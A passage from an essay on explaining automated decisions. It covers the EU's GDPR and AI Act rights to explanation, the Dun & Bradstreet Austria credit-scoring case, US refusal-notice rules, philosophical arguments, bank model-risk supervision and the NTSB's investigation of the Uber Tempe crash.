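These virtues may still leave more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different account. In their dead-salmon paper, they also construct a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so no measure of simplicity that treats the two sides alike can choose between them.

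When several explanations survive testing, some researchers recommend reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. These explanations may still overlap on what a particular person needs to know. If every remaining explanation of a lender's network implies that an applicant's flagged postcode lowered their score, the lender can tell the applicant so without knowing which explanation is right.

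## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A lender that has rerun its model with different inputs can tell a refused applicant how the flagged postcode affected the score. Lawyers in the European Union disagreed for years about whether the law required lenders to do this.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the case of a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears in neither article but is in recital 71,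 one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding by themselves.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Legislators had considered putting one in the binding text but left it in the non-binding recital. The phrase about logic also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which list what an organisation must disclose when it obtains people's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, a lender has to describe how its system works in general but doesn't have to explain why it refused a given applicant.

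Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps them use their rights. People can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it, and they can make a request under Article 15 after the decision as well as before.

An applicant who had the complete rule could work out their own result, but a lender that describes its system "in general" will rarely provide that rule. The lender is more likely to write that it considers income and payment history, and the applicant learns very little from that.

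A second gap concerned scores bought from another company. If a bank refused a loan because of a credit agency's score, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the Court on a later case. Under the ruling, an agency that automatically calculates how likely someone is to pay makes an automated decision itself if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it grants or refuses a contract.

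### A contract for 10 euros a month

The later case began when a mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, whom the court papers call CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court and argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and explained that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had been produced. The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had complied, even though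 it had disclosed nothing more since. CK then sued to have the judgment enforced.

The Vienna court that heard CK's case noticed that the information she had received contradicted the profile behind the refusal. Her credit standing was very good according to the information, but according to the profile she could not be trusted to pay 10 euros a month. The court suspected that the agency had described something other than the calculation it had used.

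To find out what the agency should disclose, the court appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the agency gave CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same number of points

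The expert also wanted the agency to list other people's scores, calculated by the same rule at around the same time, so that CK could check all this. Richard de la Tour's opinion gives the number as at least 25 comparable profiles.

The list is close to a trace. With the first four items, CK could have reproduced her own score by hand, and with the other profiles, she could have checked whether the agency used the same formula for everybody. The expert thought she needed the formula and the values to understand her profile.

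### What the Court asked for instead

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice agreed in substance with Selbst and Powles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the process works and of its result, because they cannot effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The Court then said that such an explanation must set out, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining this. The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna judges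 could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

This last suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in 2017. Wachter denied that the right existed but also helped devise a way to satisfy it.

Under the ruling, the lender can't simply send the applicant the credit model's input (2, 1, 1), its three formulas and a log of its internal values. It could write something like: "We used your income, your arrears and your postcode. At your income, either arrears or a flagged postcode is enough for a refusal. We would have approved the loan if you had earned more than 3,000 euros a month, or if you had had no arrears and lived outside the flagged postcodes." A letter that mentioned only the 3,000 euros would not be enough, because the applicant has a right to know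 that the lender used the postcode.

The Court rejected the formula and the list of steps because neither is concise and intelligible enough, without holding that they fail to explain the decision. Erasmus and colleagues think that a complete description of a network explains its output, however hard it is to follow. They could accept the whole judgment and say that the Court wants both an explanation and an effort to make it understandable. The Court accepted information about how different inputs would have changed the result because an ordinary person can understand it, without adopting a theory of explanation such as the view that causes are difference-makers. A lender with a very simple scorecard might argue that its formula is not "complex" and that customers can read it as it stands.

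The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. The Court said that if the agency's real profiling differed from the equal weighting it had described to CK, the agency must explain how it reached the real result.

The Vienna court had asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify the new explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, but pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets her see her personal data and check that they are correct, and that she can also obtain the credit profile. CK can therefore check the input data and the resulting profile, but she largely has to rely on the agency's account of the calculation in between.

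In the Houston teachers' case, by contrast, the judge was concerned that teachers could not verify their scores, and did not ask whether anyone could explain them. CK's case shows why a person may need both verification and explanation. Applying equal weights to her data would quickly show whether they produce the score behind the refusal. This replay would not tell her why the agency's model rated her so badly, but it could expose a false explanation.

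Someone other than CK may have to do the checking. If an organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

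The Vienna court had already recognized that under this arrangement, people who never see the details cannot check or dispute them. A zero-knowledge proof might help, since in principle it would let the agency prove that a stated income threshold follows from a formula it had committed to earlier, without revealing the formula.

### Enforcement, and what is in force

Hamburg's data protection authority announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company 492,000 euros for not adequately explaining automated refusals. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked why, the company replied with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not worked hard to improve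 its procedures.

Berlin's data protection authority had acted in a similar case before the SCHUFA ruling. In May 2023 it fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros after the bank's system rejected a card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit history, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. The authority penalized the bank for explaining too little, but the fine doesn't establish how much a company must explain, and companies still have few examples of explanations that a court has approved.

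The GDPR provisions that the Court interpreted are still in force in December 2026, although the EU is working on amendments. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported a day later in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament still had to settle its position before the final negotiations could start. The Commission's draft would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change would not alter what companies must tell people about an automated decision afterwards.

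Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

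Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the decision with the system's help. Suppose a loan officer reads the credit model's score, interviews the applicant and then refuses the loan. The lender could argue that the GDPR right doesn't apply because the decision wasn't fully automated, but this argument would not work against Article 86. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated refusals.

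Under the AI Act's original timetable, people could use Article 86 from 2 August 2026. But *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the omnibus package also covers the AI Act, and the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. Since Article 86 relies on that category, a delay could mean that the right applies to no systems for a while. An applicant who wants an explanation in December 2026 can more safely rely on the GDPR.

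### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and the lender must have actually considered them. Regulation B expressly rules out telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score, so the lender could not write "We refused you because your score was not above 0."

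In other ways the American rules require less than the Court of Justice does. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without stating that the applicant had lived there too briefly, or how many more years would have been enough. Our applicant might receive a notice listing "income, arrears, location" and learn what to ask about, but not that clearing the arrears alone would leave the decision unchanged.

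The commentary also suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose an applicant gets 4 points for income and 2 for payment history. If applicants who only just passed average 5 and 4, payment history has the larger gap and comes first. If all applicants average 7 and 4, income comes first. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline, but the lender doesn't have to say in the notice which baseline it used.

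Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In the credit model, arrears and a flagged postcode share one penalty of 2 points, so someone would first have to decide how to divide it between them.

### What the explanation is for

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations whether or not the law requires them. Rights restrict what decision-makers can do, so a proposed right has to protect an important and widely shared interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden.

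The interest in this case is *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of the abilities people need when they deal with powerful institutions. These are the abilities to put their interests to those who make the rules, to plan so that they can meet the rules, and to get mistakes or unfairness corrected. Josef K., in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court that condemns him. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty enough to support a right only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods such as credit.

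Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need an explanation, even though evidence of wrongdoing is easier to provide. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because Behm had bipolar disorder, and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of a "red". They would need to know why the employer thought the test was a good way to choose staff.

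Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. To challenge a decision, people need the relevant rule and the reasons in its favour. To plan, they need the rule and general facts about causes, such as what tends to make people repay their loans. Neither explanation has to describe the individual run in detail. The rule should be a high-level description, corresponding to what Creel calls functional transparency, and experts could help people use it free of charge. For the credit model, the rule would be "We approve applicants who earn more than 1,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 if they have arrears, live in a flagged postcode, or both." The lender would then have to explain why it flags postcodes.

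Vredenburgh gives the example of an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. If a seasonal worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would assign them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so the benefits they correctly claimed while out of work would look like overpayments. Replaying the calculation would produce the same false debt each time, but once the worker learns how the algorithm estimates income, they can see why the debt is wrong.

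A general rule is not always enough, though. CK also needed her own data and her actual result, because without comparing them with the agency's description, no one could see that the description didn't fit. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the individual result, which Vredenburgh does not.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, whether they want to know about a specific bureaucratic decision or something more general.

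### Whether anyone can supply it

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can provide the kind people need. People want to judge whether a decision was fair, work out what they can change, and find out whether a system harms society. Knowing which factor made the difference may not be enough for these purposes. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Loan history may matter because it shows whether someone uses credit responsibly, or merely because people with long loan histories tend to be rich. The second reason seems less fair, so the applicant also needs to know why loan history counts.

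Taylor sees three obstacles. A system may be so complex that nobody can identify which factors made the difference to its decision. An automated system also has no reasons of its own to give. And even if explanations were available, organisations would have to be far more open than bank managers were ever required to be. Taylor therefore suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes. A system that consistently favours the rich, for example, is objectionable even if nobody knows why it does so.

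The first obstacle is real for large systems but smaller for many of the decisions people want to contest. Rerunning a model with a different income or arrears can show whether the decision changes, however complicated the model is. This can miss the combined effects of several inputs and may not reveal the mechanism, but neither the Court nor most applicants ask for the mechanism.

I think the second obstacle arises from looking for reasons in the credit model, which has none, instead of asking the people who had reasons for including postcodes. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but objects that companies usually keep these secret. A law can change that, as Dun & Bradstreet found. It is harder when a trained model has picked up a pattern nobody intended. The lender then has no original reason to report, but it still chose to use the model and can say whether it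 is willing to defend the pattern.

American lenders have given reasons in their refusal notices for fifty years, which suggests that they can manage the burden on a large scale, although those reasons are much less detailed than the ones Taylor has in mind.

Judging a system by its outcomes works well for patterns that no individual can see. For example, statistics on thousands of decisions can show whether the flagged postcodes are mostly poor neighbourhoods, which one refused applicant cannot tell. But a system with fair results overall can still get one person's case wrong, for instance by having the wrong address on file. Statistics would not have helped CK, whose complaint was that her own score made no sense.

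### Explanations made up afterwards

Babic and Cohen (2023) worry instead that companies will supply explanations that look good but are false. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, they criticize software such as LIME, which explains a complex model's decision by fitting a simple model to it afterwards.

A hypothetical law school uses applicants' college grades and entrance exam scores to predict who will do well. A linear model misclassifies 9 of 150 students. A small neural network misclassifies only 6, but its boundary between admission and rejection is a curve that nobody can state as a simple formula. To explain a rejection, the school draws a straight line that follows the curve closely near an average applicant but diverges from it farther away. At an exam score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, while the network requires at least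 3.4. A rejected student with that score who relied on the line would aim for too low a grade average.

The software can draw a new line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen think this makes things worse, because the school then gives different people different formulas for decisions by the same model. They compare the school to someone who ends a date by saying they never go out with men under six feet, but a month later is seeing a man who is 5 feet 8. They conclude that such explanations are insincere by design. Where possible, they would rather the school use the linear model and accept a few more mistakes.

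The comparison is fair when a company presents a local approximation as its general rule. But explanations can differ between people and still be true. If two applicants each earn 2,000 euros, clearing the arrears would get a loan for the one who lives outside the flagged postcodes but not for the one who lives inside them. The lender can establish both facts by running its own model rather than a simpler substitute. Babic and Cohen limit their argument to substitutes, and they accept that letting people try different inputs on the real model can be of some use.

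Their criticism therefore weakens part of Vredenburgh's proposal more than it weakens the Court's. Vredenburgh suggests that organisations could keep using a complex algorithm to make decisions and explain them with a simpler version, after testing whether the outputs match. If the outputs match poorly for people like the applicant, the explanation describes rules that the organisation did not apply, which the Court does not allow. A counterfactual computed on the real model avoids this problem, although a company can still mention only the change that suits it.

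### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Three years later, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, proposed giving people a right to a justification instead. They distinguish a *motivating* reason, which is what moved somebody to act, from a *normative* reason, which is what counts in favour of the act. For example, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease donates blood to get it tested. This is his motivating reason, but it doesn't justify the donation, because his doctor could have done the test without putting other people at risk.

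Babic and colleagues argue that software like LIME is meant to provide motivating reasons (what actually led to a decision) but cannot, whereas people can give normative reasons (what justifies it) even if the model is a black box. Similarly, an appeal court considers whether the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion are sound, and normally leaves aside what really moved the judge. People also trust paracetamol because of the trials and regulators behind it, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

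In the main example, an algorithm places a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Tom deserves to hear why his place is acceptable. That justification should reflect how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and which considerations, such as race, should never count. If 50 older white patients in poor health fill the first 50 places and 50 young black patients in good health fill the rest, such a justification will be very hard to find.

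This proposal addresses whether the lender should use postcodes at all, which a purely causal explanation leaves open. It also puts the responsibility on people, since Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate moral reasoning.

However, another of their examples suggests that a justification often depends on an explanation. They describe an algorithm for allocating organs that is transparent and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system doesn't always lead people to trust it. But people have a good reason to distrust this algorithm, and they know that reason only because they can see how the algorithm works. If it were a black box, the hospital could give Tom a sincere justification based on need and survival rates, unaware that his car had also lowered his chances.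 Outcome statistics would reveal the flaw only if somebody thought to compare patients by the cars they drive.

The lender is in the same position with postcodes. It can't justify their effect on an applicant until it knows that they had one.

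## What regulators and investigators need

A refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision, but a regulator looking into the same refusal usually asks whether the lender's rule is lawful, whether the lender had good grounds for the design, and whether the same fault will happen again.

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt separates questions about how a system produces its outputs from questions about how people designed, tested and governed it. In this scheme, traceability concerns the evidence an investigation needs. Someone has to record it while the system is running, because nobody can later compute an explanation from data that no longer exist.

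Suppose a regulator suspects that the lender's flagged postcodes exclude people of a particular ethnic origin. It needs the traces of every application, and it needs to be able to rerun them with different inputs. If it reruns all the refusals from flagged postcodes with x3 set to 0, the decision changes only for people who have no arrears and earn more than 1,000 but no more than 3,000 euros a month. The regulator now knows whom the list excludes, which it could not have learned by replaying the refusals unchanged. If most of those people belong to one ethnic group, it has a case to put to the lender.

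The lender may answer that borrowers in those districts miss more payments. No trace contains the reasons for drawing up the list, so the regulator has to ask for the analysis the lender had at the time, the alternatives it considered and the name of whoever approved the list. Kroll's wide sense of traceability includes such records. Kroll also recommends distrusting any system that seriously affects people if its makers did not document how they developed it.

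Whether a fault will recur depends on its cause. Suppose a trace has x3 = 1 for an applicant whose postcode is not on the list. A clerk may have mistyped one address, or a software update may have shifted the whole list by a row, giving thousands of people the wrong value. The single trace looks the same in both cases, but an investigator could tell them apart by comparing traces from before and after the update.

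### Documents, logs and instructions under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a *deployer* uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. In the 2024 text published by the Council of the EU, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Articles 11 to 13 cover what providers of high-risk systems must write down, what the systems must be able to log and what providers must tell deployers.

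Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes into use. An annex lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must also document its key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". This is the closest the three articles come to requiring an explanation of why the lender uses postcodes. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

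The provider writes the documentation before the system makes any decisions, so it does not explain individual ones. The stated rationale may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, the provider can explain why it included postcodes in the data, but it may not know what the trained model learned to do with them. Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own documentation, because the Act reserves assessment by an outside body for other kinds of system. When an outside body does examine a system, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

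Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so a lender's log could record every refusal and software update but omit the exact weights, the random seed or the value that a database returned. That log might satisfy the article but lack the information needed to reproduce a decision.

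Logs can also disappear long before the documents do. They must generally be kept for at least six months, so an investigator who arrives eight months after a decision may find full design documentation but no record of the decision. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with their other regulatory records, possibly for longer.

Under Article 13, a deployer, such as a bank that buys a scoring system, must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a page with the current text, the instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to collect and interpret its logs. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so they can omit this if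 the system has no such capability. The system must still be transparent enough for the bank to use it properly, though the article doesn't specify how much transparency that requires.

Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can demand the documentation and any logs the provider controls. When a provider learns that its system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 20 requires it to "immediately investigate the causes". Merely replaying the harmful decision would hardly meet that requirement. But the article doesn't specify what counts as finding a cause, so a provider might stop at "the input was wrong" when the regulator wants to know why nobody noticed.

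### When these duties begin

None of this binds the lender yet. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation under Article 86 therefore probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

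The amendment did not change Articles 12 and 13. It changed Article 11 to let somewhat larger companies use the simplified documentation form that the Act had reserved for small and medium-sized ones. Its most important effect on investigations may come from a clause that exempts systems already in use before the new date from the duties, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender that puts its model into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it without ever writing down why it flags postcodes.

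Late technical standards were one of the legislators' main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a separate logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In July 2026 the EU still described the preparation of standards as delayed, and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates. The standards matter because the Act requires "appropriate" traceability but doesn't specify which values a credit model has to log.

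### What bank supervisors ask of a model

Bank supervisors have dealt with hard-to-check models for much longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers the losses a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or its staff misuse it. The agencies asked banks to have models validated by people with the expertise and independence to challenge the developers.

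To assess *conceptual soundness*, the validators had to examine the model's design, the choice of data and variables, and the evidence that these suited the purpose. They also had to monitor the model in use and carry out *outcomes analysis*, which compares its forecasts with what happened. In a back-test, for example, they would check forecasts against outcomes from a period that the developers had not used to build the model.

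The lender's postcodes show why a supervisor might want both. Suppose the lender drew up its list after a factory closed and many people nearby fell behind on their loans. A back-test over the following year might look excellent. A validator who asked why an address should affect repayment would find that it was a proxy for a temporary loss of jobs, and would expect the model to fail once the factory reopened. Outcome testing would reveal the failure later and only in part, because the lender turns away many applicants from those postcodes and never learns whether they would have repaid.

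Later rules deal with AI more directly. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles, published in 2023 and in effect since May 2024, suggest that banks consider how explainable a model is when judging its complexity, which in turn affects how closely they should examine it. Guideline E-23 from Canada's bank supervisor explicitly covers AI models and takes effect in May 2027. The OCC's 2026 framework for examiners focuses on how a bank controls its AI, so a bank might do well under it even if it can't explain a model's individual outputs.

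The Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, examined such models in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper finds that few authorities have explicit rules on explainability. Banks instead face implicit requirements in rules on documentation, validation and governance, which complex models may be unable to satisfy. Explanation techniques such as Shapley values are unlikely to solve this problem, according to the paper, because their results can be unstable or inaccurate.

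Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks with suitable safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, they suggest restricting the types of risk the models may cover, or setting an output floor, a level below which the capital requirement cannot fall however low the model's estimate is. A floor lets the supervisor limit the damage from a mistaken model without having to know why it is mistaken. This is sensible for a capital requirement, where the risk is that a single number is too low, but it is harder to see what the equivalent of a floor would be for a refused loan.

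### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not decide who is legally liable. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's stored data.

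| Seconds before impact | What the system registered or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; the software classifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
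| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's path; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path; a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 | The system sounds a warning and starts to slow the SUV |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The SUV was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit Herzberg. The log rules out some explanations. Darkness, for instance, did not hide her from the sensors, which picked her up more than five seconds before the impact. But the log does not explain why the software kept treating her as if she were standing still while she steadily crossed the road, or why it did almost nothing for a whole second after it detected the danger.

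The NTSB needed to know how Uber had designed the software to make sense of the system's behavior. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Although the system tracked her for several seconds, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path each time it changed its classification.

Uber's engineers had deliberately made the software hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because the system raised many false alarms and braking hard for each one would also be dangerous. They relied on the operator to act during that second. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system would only sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The software was doing what its makers had intended, though a reader of the log might suspect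 a computer fault.

Reruns supplied further evidence. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The SUV avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber fed the recorded sensor data into a later version of its software, which recognised a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo's test is more informative about causes because it isolates the decision to switch the braking off. Uber had changed several things in the new version, so its test is good evidence that the repair works in this case but doesn't show which change mattered most.

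None of this explains why the operator failed to brake. A camera inside the SUV showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, and phone records indicated that she was streaming a television show. The driving software's log would have shown only that she touched the wheel too late.

The investigators then asked why Uber relied so heavily on the operator's attention. Interviews and company documents showed that Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. Supervisors could catch operators using their phones by watching cabin recordings, but they rarely watched them. The company's test division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

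The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of protection against their growing complacency, all of which it traced to the company's safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Among other things, it recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, which nobody could have identified as a remedy from the log.

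The NTSB's organisational findings are less certain than its technical ones. Engineers can rerun the braking software, but they cannot repeat the evening with a second operator in the car to see whether the outcome changes. The NTSB therefore had to rely on interviews, company records and existing research on people who monitor automation. The organisational findings may still matter more for preventing the next crash. If Uber had fixed only how its software tracks pedestrians, a single inattentive operator would still have been the last defence against the next situation its engineers had not anticipated.

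Prosecutors, working from much the same events, had to decide instead whether anyone had committed a crime, which a list of contributing factors doesn't settle. They concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers think explanation is the wrong thing to demand of a system that works. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing a computer's results, without having to follow the steps, if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. The grounds for trust are tests that the program does what its designers intended and matches the world, checks that its results hold up when assumptions change, a history of success and failure, and expert judgement.

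*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out arguments against requiring explainability and then replies to them. Alex John London points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. If they reject a more accurate diagnostic system because it is opaque, some patients' diseases will go undetected. Maya Krishnan argues that the distribution of outcomes can reveal discrimination without explanations, and that developers can correct it without looking inside the model.

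Krishnan's point is a strong one for regulators, but they may not be able to decide what to do next from statistics alone. If the lender's refusals fall mainly on one group, the regulator also needs to know whether the cause is the list of postcodes, the threshold or faulty records of arrears, because each calls for a different remedy.

Testing also covers only the conditions somebody thought to test. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Developers generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they don't understand the system well enough to predict them. At Tempe, a high success rate at crosswalks would have been little evidence of how the system would handle a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. An engineer who knew what the design left out could have predicted the problem.

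A defender of reliability can fairly reply that such a system was never reliable in the required sense. Durán's notion of reliability covers how people specified, coded, used and maintained the system, and whether its inputs are relevant by expert standards. Buijsman notes that a program that predicted criminality from faces would fail this test even if its measured accuracy were high. But to check reliability in this demanding sense, a regulator needs much of what Article 11 requires, including the assumptions and the reasons for the design. With that information, the regulator can do without an account of every output.

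Buijsman's main objection accepts that outcomes are what count. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people make the final choice. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. Institutions also have to correct mistakes, which is harder if nobody knows why they happened.

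The evidence that explanations would help is mixed. Buijsman reports that in several studies, showing people counterfactuals or the importance of each input made little or no difference to their performance, although explanations tailored to make an answer easy to check have reduced overreliance. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to reject it. One could still argue that people are entitled to challenge decisions about their lives even when the results are good on average.

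Regulators could therefore require an explanation of the *decision*, with opaque systems used in ways that let people provide one. A lender might let a language model search applications for missing documents or inconsistent figures, while a loan officer decides by a short published rule. The officer could then explain a refusal without knowing how the model works, provided that the model's search had not steered the result. Lending leaves time for this division of labour, but a car with 1.2 seconds to avoid a pedestrian does not. For the car, the regulator has to judge the opaque system itself, using its tests and its makers' reasons for believing that those tests were enough.

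## What people overseeing a running system need

The operator overseeing the Uber test car at Tempe had only seconds to work out what was going wrong, while the investigators had more than a year. An overseer has to anticipate what a system will do, notice when it goes wrong and choose a correction that works, often while more decisions are pending.

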